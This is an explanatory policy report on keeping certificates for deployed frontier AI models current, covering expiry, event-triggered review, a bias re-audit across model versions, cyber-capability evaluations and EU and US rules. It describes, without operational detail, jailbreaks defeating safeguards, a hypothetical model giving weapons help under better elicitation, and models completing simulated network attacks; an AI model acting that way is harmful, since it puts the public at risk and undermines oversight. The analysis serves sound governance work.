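# Keeping Certificates for Deployed Frontier AI Models Current: Expiry, Renewal and Event-Triggered Review

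## What would a certificate for a deployed frontier model attest?

Certification is a proposed form of oversight for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An independent body would assess a model against stated requirements and then issue a certificate, a dated statement that the model met them. Aircraft, medical devices and factories' quality systems have had certificates for decades, so many of the procedures already exist. Certifying AI models is awkward because so much happens after the assessment. Developers retrain and reconfigure models that people are already using, users find ways round the protections, and researchers learn things about a model that nobody knew when it passed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*,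 a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

### Conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the general practice of checking things against requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations maintain for it, covers a sequence that can be summarised in four steps.

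Certification starts with written requirements, and how detailed they are determines how much an assessor can do later. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) works through a precise case, the automatic emergency brake of a car. A public authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the brake must handle. The developer then uses statistical tests to show that the brake's neural network meets the limit. The resulting certificate has a definite scope and trigger for recertification. The paper leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. These models are harder to certify than a brake, which has one job, because nobody can list the situations in which people will use a chatbot.

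Second, an independent body assesses the object. Under ISO/IEC's strict test, the assessor must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the object. A consultant who works under the developer's control fails that test.

Third, the body decides, and if the decision is favourable, it issues a certificate with a scope, which is the range of objects or characteristics covered. Only this third-party statement is called "certification", while a provider's own statement is a "declaration". A system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, is therefore at most a declaration, even if it quotes outside testers.

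In the last step, follow-up, the body repeats its checks to keep the certificate valid. It can also suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, or revoke it. The vocabulary had no entry for expiry until the 2020 edition.

### Four things the certificate could cover

A certificate can cover a product, process, service or system, according to ISO's general-audience web page *Conformity assessment*. A frontier model could plausibly be certified under several of these categories, and the choice determines how quickly the certificate becomes outdated.

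The narrowest thing a certificate could cover is the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. An assessor can identify the file exactly by its digital fingerprint, which settles any dispute about whether it has changed. A certificate for the weights would record what they can do under a stated amount of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to reveal capabilities. But the public rarely uses a commercial model's weights on their own.

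People use a model with safeguards. These include refusal training, which is part of the weights, and external measures such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, limits on access, and monitoring. The full product also has tools such as web search or a code terminal, memory, and standing instructions from the developer. Brundage and colleagues list about a dozen such settings that can change a product's behaviour without any change to the weights, including the rules that route users' requests between models. They also point out that the safety of a whole system can't simply be inferred from the safety of its parts. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when software breaks the job into a long chain of tool calls.

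The fourth candidate is the developer's processes for testing models, approving releases and responding to incidents. Certificates for management systems work this way in other industries. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), from ISO's committee on conformity assessment (CASCO), states that such a certificate covers the management system and not the organisation or its products. A process certificate can remain valid through many model updates because it doesn't describe any particular version of the model.

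Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. They point out that a flagship product may be well controlled while a customer's private version runs with looser guardrails, and that a thief who steals the weights gets them without the safeguards. This is a good reason to audit companies, but it does less to justify certifying them, since a hospital choosing a model wants to know about the system it will run. The certificate should probably cover the deployed configuration (weights, safeguards and tools together), with the developer's processes as part of the evidence.

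### The argument behind the certificate

A list of passed tests does not show that something as open-ended as a chatbot is safe enough. Somebody also has to explain why those tests are the right ones. Other safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

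Their worked sketch concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. Testing could not measure a rate that low, so the safety case has to rely on an argument. The sketch uses an "inability" argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. The scope includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case.

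Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. For keeping certificates current, safety cases have one clear advantage over a list of test scores, because their assumptions are written down and someone can check whether they still hold.

### A year in the life of one model

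Suppose an independent body certifies two claims in January about an invented model, Heron. The inability claim is that, even without its safeguards, Heron gives too little help with biological weapons to matter. The safeguards claim is that Heron's classifiers and refusals block help with cyberattacks. The table shows how each of six events from the following year, taken alone, would affect four versions of the January certificate. "Open" means that the January evidence no longer settles the matter.

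| Event | Weights | Model with safeguards | Product with tools | Developer's processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: the developer fine-tunes Heron on medical questions | Open | Open | Open | Holds |
| May: the developer loosens a cyber classifier after complaints about needless refusals | Holds | Open | Open | Holds |
| July: a jailbreak that defeats the cyber safeguards spreads on a forum | Holds | False | False | Holds |
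| August: Heron gains a code terminal and memory | Holds | Holds | Open | Holds |
| October: researchers with better prompts and tools get weapons help that the January testers could not | False | False | False | Open |
| December: a mail-order laboratory takes over hands-on work that the January argument treated as the main barrier | Open | Open | Open | Holds |

The last column covers only the company's processes, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The claim about them remains true through July because the company handled the jailbreak as its procedures require, even if the jailbreak harmed people.

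Heron's six events come down to four ways in which a true certificate becomes false.

A deployed model can change after it is certified. By March, for example, the certificate may still be true of the January version, but nobody runs that version any more. The developer has a record of each change, but not of its effects. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes how training a model on medicine can change a tenth of its legal answers while its average accuracy stays level, so it still passes the usual tests. The paper reports this pattern for medical and legal updates to its two main models and for ten public fine-tunes. Its models have 72 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by frontier standards, so the exact share may not carry over. The proposed remedy is for the developer to declare beforehand which answers an update may alter, run the new version alongside the old on real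 traffic, and count every altered decision outside the declared area.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that when a company builds on somebody else's model, the owner may update it outside the company's control, so the company cannot freeze the assessed version the way aircraft makers freeze flight software.

The safeguards weaken even though the developer has made no change that would appear in a change log. In July the classifiers are the same as in January, but they stop fewer attacks because attackers have learned to get around them.

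**Knowledge of the model improves.** Heron could already give that help in January, but the testers missed it and researchers found it in October. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that people discover these models' capabilities after training, whereas an ordinary engineering project specifies them first. An inability claim therefore always depends partly on how thoroughly people tested the model.

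**The world changes.** The conclusion about Heron's risk could need redoing by December even if its weights, its safeguards and everyone's understanding of it stayed the same. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers AI in machines that act on the physical world, calls certification from a pre-deployment snapshot "poorly matched" to systems whose environments and data keep shifting. It recommends tying each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid.

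Only the first of the four shows up as a change to the product. A rule that called for reassessment at each new version of Heron would have caught the March event, probably the August one and perhaps the May one, but none of the others.

### Keeping it current

Certification schemes have three tools for keeping certificates current. The bluntest is expiry, where a certificate is valid for a set period and lapses unless a renewal audit supports a new one. Expiry works even if nobody notices that something has changed. With a one-year certificate, an assessor would have seen all six of Heron's events, though the March event would have waited ten months.

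Scheduled surveillance audits, which are smaller checks between certification and renewal, shorten the wait between reviews. They suit things that change slowly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest deep reviews of governance and safety culture once or twice a year. For releases and serious incidents, they prefer event-triggered review, which starts when a defined event occurs. This is much faster, but someone has to define the event beforehand and someone has to notice it. For the fastest-moving settings, they want automated monitoring, which could feed a "live certification" that drops in status as soon as an assumption fails. They concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change should require recertification.

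None of this is useful unless someone has the power to act on a bad result. If Heron's certifier suspends the certificate in July, Heron can keep answering questions, because the certifier has power only over the certificate. Restricting the model requires a law or contract that ties access to the certificate, or a developer willing to do so voluntarily.

### What exists today

No general certificate for frontier models appears to be in force anywhere as of late November 2026. Instead, there are developers' own policies, reporting duties, and a few audit laws. Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits how long certificates remain valid, but it applies to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such.

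California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets large developers design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trust combined with government checking. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires published safety frameworks and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers substantial compliance with the act and the company's internal controls. In Heron's terms, this audit belongs in the last column of the table.

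California considered a certification scheme for models but did not enact it. Early drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), had private bodies certify models and decertify those that fell short. Under one draft, a developer facing a lawsuit would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate at the time of the injury, so whether the certificate was current could have affected the case. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 has the state designate expert auditors, obliges no developer to hire one, and disclaims any endorsement of a model. An earlier draft had auditors assess whether a model meets minimum safety requirements, but the final text has them assess internal controls, processes and systems. Certification to ISO 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is the nearest thing to a model certificate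 that a developer can get now, and it also covers internal processes and systems. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* names ISO 42001 among the frameworks whose audits might count towards California's requirements.

At the federal level, the United States has a voluntary framework for government evaluations and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Bills that would require audits, or create ways to shut down a dangerous system, had not become law as of November, according to Tam's *United States*. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would license private verifiers and let the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unsound. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

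In the newest proposal, from November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended binding safety standards, ongoing assessment of models by licensed verifiers, and authority for state officials to halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. A developer could challenge the order in court only after it had taken effect. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the recommendations need legislation, so California does not yet have this power.

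## How quickly does evidence about a deployed model go out of date?

A certificate's validity period should depend on how quickly the evidence behind it goes out of date, which very few people have measured. New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which assumes the tool behaves much the same throughout. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this assumption on language models by running the same bias audit three times over 13 months.

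### The same audit a year later

In this venture capital audit, Facchini gave AI models a pitch for a language-learning start-up and a short profile of its founder, then asked each model whether to invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Half the founders had gone to Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half to a less prestigious university in the same country. The 36 names and six universities make 216 different founders, and each model judged every founder 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls per model. Facchini ran the audit on models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 14 September 2025, and exactly a year later on newer models from the same companies and one from Anthropic. A third round in October 2026 used six pitches instead of one, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

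By the second round, three of the four original models were gone. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411. Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, had removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to call it. An audit of the Google or Mistral model would now apply to a model its developer no longer offered.

OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated identifier, which customers use to request one fixed version, so Facchini could send it the same prompts again. On average, the model gave founders from elite universities €16,950 more than the others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini mostly reports this premium as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the amounts. It fell from 0.47 in 2025 to 0.37 in 2026, and was 0.38 five weeks later.

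Whether the drop from 0.47 to 0.37 is statistically significant depends on what counts as the sample. It is significant if every call is a separate observation (p = 0.029, below the conventional threshold of 0.05), but not if the sample is the 36 names (p = 0.585), as a claim about founders in general requires. Facchini also tested nine effects together, including those of gender, origin and the university's country, and found a difference between the two years even with the names as the sample (p = 0.005). This is fair evidence that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed, but weak evidence about any particular bias. Small shifts can still matter to a certifier. Under a rule capping the premium at 0.40, GPT-4.1 would have failed in 2025 and passed in 2026 without its customers changing anything.

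Customers who lose a model usually move to its successor, and it would be convenient if the old audit moved with them. All four successors differed from their predecessors across the nine effects taken together. DeepSeek's case shows how misleading the old audit could be:

- DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders slightly more often than the rest, a gap of 7 percentage points, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more.
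- Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, cut the gap in amounts to about €9,400 and widened the gap in who received funding to 33 points.

An auditor who looked only at the size of the cheques would have recorded an improvement. The choice of measure also matters for Mistral's successor. Its premium fell from about €24,100 to €19,700, but Cohen's d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day, so the other three comparisons reflect both a change of model and a year between tests.

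The five-week repeats are harder to interpret. Facchini found no reliable change in GPT-4.1 or in the DeepSeek and Mistral successors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passes the strict test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of its September run, so the model may just be unsteady. Claude could be unsteady too, since Facchini repeated each run only once. The sixth model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had been replaced by a newer version by October.

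The direction of the bias persisted. Elite founders received more money in all sixteen runs on the original pitch, and in October the premium persisted in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. Facchini concludes that the bias is common to the whole class of models, but that the audit result applies only to one model on one date. A finding such as "these models favour elite graduates" may therefore stay accurate for longer than any figure for the size of the bias.

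The study has a single author and covers one kind of task. The 2025 records do not show which model answered, and Facchini chose most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. Facchini discloses using Claude to draft much of the text and help write the analysis scripts, and one of the Claude versions used was Fable 5.1, which the study audits. More importantly for frontier certificates, the study measures bias, not catastrophic risk. Anyone can measure a bias like this one by asking enough ordinary questions, but help with a weapon may appear only when an expert spends days looking for it. The two kinds of evidence may therefore not go out of date at the same rate.

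### Changes behind the name

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model can change while customers keep using the same name. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for instance by altering the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name or removes it. The answers alone aren't enough to determine which has happened, and Facchini cannot tell which explains the shift in GPT-4.1.

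Facchini recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. Nobody outside OpenAI knew when or how it had updated them. Those models are no longer current, and four of the companies in Facchini's study offer identifiers for fixed versions. But even Anthropic's promise of a fixed version, the firmest of the four, excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. As with Heron's loosened classifier, only a certificate that covered the safeguards would have needed review.

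Facchini read the documentation and contracts of the five developers and Together AI, as they stood in late October 2026, to find out how much notice customers get. The notice periods apply to models on general release.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice in the case that Facchini followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
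| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare the notice given with a stated minimum for only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half the minimum. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model or advance warning of changes, and the companies can edit their documentation at any time. Facchini coded these documents alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms.

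A model's retirement is hard to miss, but a redirect to another model is easier to overlook. On 8 October 2026, Google's changelog recorded that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still worked, so a customer who never read the changelog would have had no reason to suspect that the model had changed. Facchini proposes that every response identify the version that produced it, and that announcements of redirects and retirements prompt a new audit.

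The same confusion can arise before a model reaches its first customer. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different points in its training, and several can share one product name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10.

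With only ten attempts each, two identical models that succeed half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. But the newer checkpoint also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems that the earlier one had failed to complete. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also rates the newer checkpoint as much stronger. It places that checkpoint about seven months ahead of the previous trend and the earlier one close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time.

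Epoch AI also reports that the earlier checkpoint was internal and that Anthropic's partners received the stronger one on 7 April. AISI's first published result therefore described a weaker model than the one in use, and a certificate based on it would have been wrong on its first day. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and deployed files would have caught the error with little effort.

### Better tests of the same weights

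A fingerprint doesn't help when people learn to get more out of an unchanged file. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, is the clearest example of how much difference elicitation can make. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

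The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that connects the model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but matching the settings barely narrows the gap. The Standard harness scores 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort, while the Provider Adapter scores 98.6% and 98.0%. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain their better results.

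ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because the Standard one compares companies' models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A certificate claiming that a model is incapable of something dangerous needs the second kind of evidence.

Both scores in that comparison appeared together, so neither had gone out of date. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the better result came later. OpenAI released the model on 9 July 2026. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a developer's account of its own product, although ARC Prize's later figures for Astra make it easier to believe. OpenAI adds that it already used both settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex,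 so the lower score never described the products that most people were using.

AISI has found effects in hacking similar to those in puzzle games. With the security company Irregular, it gave models released in or before November 2025 much larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities. Attempts with the larger budget cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

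AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same effect as a change in time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. If a safety case like Buhl and colleagues' had relied on tests that stopped at 2.5 million tokens, this sixfold increase could have used up much of its one-year buffer even without any new techniques.

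AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit to track trends, because a fixed limit lets it compare models released at different times. It acknowledges that results under this limit understate what the models can do. A certifier who used those trend figures to support an inability claim would be using them for a purpose AISI did not design them for.

Some of this is due to poor testing rather than ageing, since a certifier could have paid for the larger budget in January. But the evidence also ages as tokens get cheaper. A budget that only a government would spend on one attack this year may be affordable to a criminal group next year, even if the model's weights haven't changed. There may also be no budget at which a tester can safely stop. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that performance rose with computing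 budget without levelling off.

The effect of extra compute varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with compute budgets roughly ten to a thousand times the usual ones, and found large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, AISI reports that every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, evidence about a model's hacking ability will probably go out of date sooner than evidence about its medical advice.

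McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gain more from a large testing budget than older ones do. A test with a modest budget may therefore underestimate each generation by more than the last. If so, reusing the budget from last year's certificate would make the test less accurate, even if the tester followed it exactly.

### The missing decay rate

None of this yields a figure such as "half the evidence is out of date after eight months". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the language of half-lives for models that would keep learning from their users, and recommends that regulators require "validity horizons". It gives no number, and it describes such models as still some way off at the frontier. No published study appears to have measured how quickly evidence about dangerous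 capabilities goes out of date for any deployed model.

The existing results can't be combined into a single estimate of how quickly evidence goes out of date. Facchini covers a one-year interval but measures bias. AISI measures a dangerous capability, but its Mythos results come from two checkpoints, and its budget experiments compare amounts of computing rather than dates.

Researchers could directly measure how quickly evidence goes out of date by repeating a dangerous-capability test on one deployed model every few months, using both the original method and the best method available at the time. Repeating the original method would expose changes in how the developer serves the model, and the newer method would show how much elicitation had improved. Researchers would need either the developer's confirmation that the weights had not changed or a model whose weights they hold themselves.

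Even then, a half-life might be the wrong description, because it suits gradual change and most of the clear changes above were sudden. Google redirected a name, Anthropic supplied a newer checkpoint, and OpenAI switched on two settings. An average over many models could help a regulator choose a maximum validity period, but it would be little help in judging whether a particular certificate was still true on a given day.

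## What must be renewed or reviewed under today's rules?

The EU AI Act provides for expiring certificates for high-risk AI systems, but not for frontier models. Under Article 44, a certificate can last up to five years if the system is covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys. The limit is four years for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring. A general-purpose model is outside both lists until somebody builds it into such a system, and even then the certificate would cover the system, not the model.

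The Article 44 certificates come from notified bodies, which are independent assessors approved by national authorities. Under Article 43, as the EU originally adopted it, only biometric systems among those listed in Annex III may have to go to a notified body. Developers of hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and most other Annex III systems assess their own systems, which therefore have no certificate that could expire.

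A provider must apply to extend a certificate, and the extension depends on a re-assessment. If a notified body finds between renewals that a system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the certificate is not yet due for renewal. Article 3 defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Providers therefore have a reason to declare early how a system will change, much as *Where Did the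 Update Go?* proposes for fine-tuning. A new jailbreak is not a modification, so the certificate stands until the notified body notices the problem.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus but did not change the wording of Article 44. Holistic AI's *Article 44 Certificates*, which checks its copy against the EU's consolidated text, lists the article as unchanged since adoption.

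### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce "systemic risks", broadly the large-scale harms that such models could cause. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out one way of meeting these duties in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

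Signatories keep two documents up to date. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The Model Report covers one model, or sometimes several related ones, and goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report therefore resembles a safety case with its assumptions written down.

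A developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the tools available to it have changed materially, for instance through further training or a larger computing budget.
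- People are using the model differently, or building it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Better testing methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

These grounds are broad enough to cover all six of Heron's events, including the one in December, when the mail-order laboratory undermined the argument about weapons although Heron itself had not changed. But the developer has to form the belief, and a company that isn't looking for bad news may go a long time without reasonable grounds for it.

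An update requires the developer to repeat the full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change, so Heron's medical fine-tuning and its code terminal would both have had to wait. It is less clear whether loosening the classifier counts as a change to "a model", since the classifier sits outside the weights. For events that the developer didn't cause, the deadline is only a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them, so Heron's July jailbreak would have no fixed date for review.

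There is also a calendar duty. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Industry critics object that this produces redundant paperwork, since a developer may have to describe a model again when little about it has changed. The chapter already goes a long way to meet them. Developers can refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, and they can skip the six-monthly update in any of three cases:

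- The model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model that meets the code's criteria.

The first exemption is arguably too broad. Scheduled reviews are most useful for catching things nobody has noticed, and several of Heron's problems arose while the model stayed the same. Read literally, the exemption would let a developer whose model hadn't changed skip the one review that might have turned up the October finding. The duty also covers only a company's most capable models, so an older model can fall outside it while customers are still using it. OpenAI, for example, was still selling GPT-4.1 when Facchini repeated the start-up audit a year later. A short update that reports only new evidence and weakened assumptions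 might be a better answer to the complaint about paperwork.

The Framework has a longer cycle. The developer must assess it every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that events have undermined the Framework. The assessment covers whether the developer has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is adequate for its models, including what it expects to do with them over the next 12 months. The judgement about the model itself is renewed through the Model Report.

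The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm. It runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights.
- **Ten days:** a death.
- **Fifteen days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

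These deadlines also apply when the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Model Report is the closest thing to a renewable certificate now in use for frontier models. Unlike with a certificate, however, the developer makes the judgement itself, and no approval lapses if an update is late.

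### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 100 septillion (10²⁶) computing operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks that explain how they manage catastrophic risk. They must review the framework every year and, if they change it materially, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

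SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model at or before its release. This is the law's only regular duty that requires a developer to revisit a particular publicly available model, and the developer has considerable discretion over when it applies. Each company's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and disagree about whether a new report is needed.

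SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't require them to reassess the model afterwards, whereas the EU code makes a serious incident a ground for updating the Model Report.

*Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, because governments have to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Quarterly summaries and incident reports suit that aim, but they are less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether January's assessment of Heron is still true.

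New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and incident reports, and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of these state laws that requires a regular outside review, in the form of an annual audit. The audit examines the company, so Heron's developer could pass it in the same month that a jailbreak defeats Heron's safeguards.

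| Rule | Duty | Timing | What the duty re-examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Update the Model Report | When events undermine its justification; every six months for top models, with exemptions | Model |
| EU code | Assess the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if events undermine it | Document and company |
| SB 53 | Review the framework | Every year | Document |
| SB 53 | Summarise risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Company's use of its models |
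| SB 53 | Report on a new or substantially modified model | At or before release | Model |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The incident only |
| RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | The incident only |
| SB 315 | Hire an independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | Company |

Two other California measures concern auditors. SB 813 provides for optional auditors, and AB 1405 deals with registering AI auditors. Neither sets a deadline for reviewing a frontier model again.

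### Federal bills

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, would go further. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. It would keep SB 53's annual framework review, quarterly summaries and reports on modified models, but cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours. It would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own frameworks.

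A company could pass that audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The bill therefore adds a licensed verifier for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough to ensure that a frontier model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

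The verifier chooses how often to report, but must report at least every six months. If it concludes from new information, emerging capabilities or changes to a model that an earlier favourable finding is "no longer valid", it must issue a supplementary report within seven days. This comes close to withdrawing a certificate once it becomes false. It would cover Heron's October problem, which was a discovery about the model rather than an incident as the bill defines it.

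The developer then has a week to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that is enough. Both answers must reach the government within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. So four weeks could pass between the verifier changing its mind and the developer formally answering the government, although officials would see the verifier's report in the first week. The model can stay in use throughout unless the government uses separate emergency powers.

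Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a modification is substantial if it significantly changes how a developer deploys a model and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Such a change could be releasing the model's weights, allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding a feature. Heron's code terminal would probably qualify, but the medical fine-tuning might not, because it changed the model but not how people could use it. The definition is also partly circular, since a change counts only if it needs a new assessment. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), the criteria are among three sets of rules that a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write.

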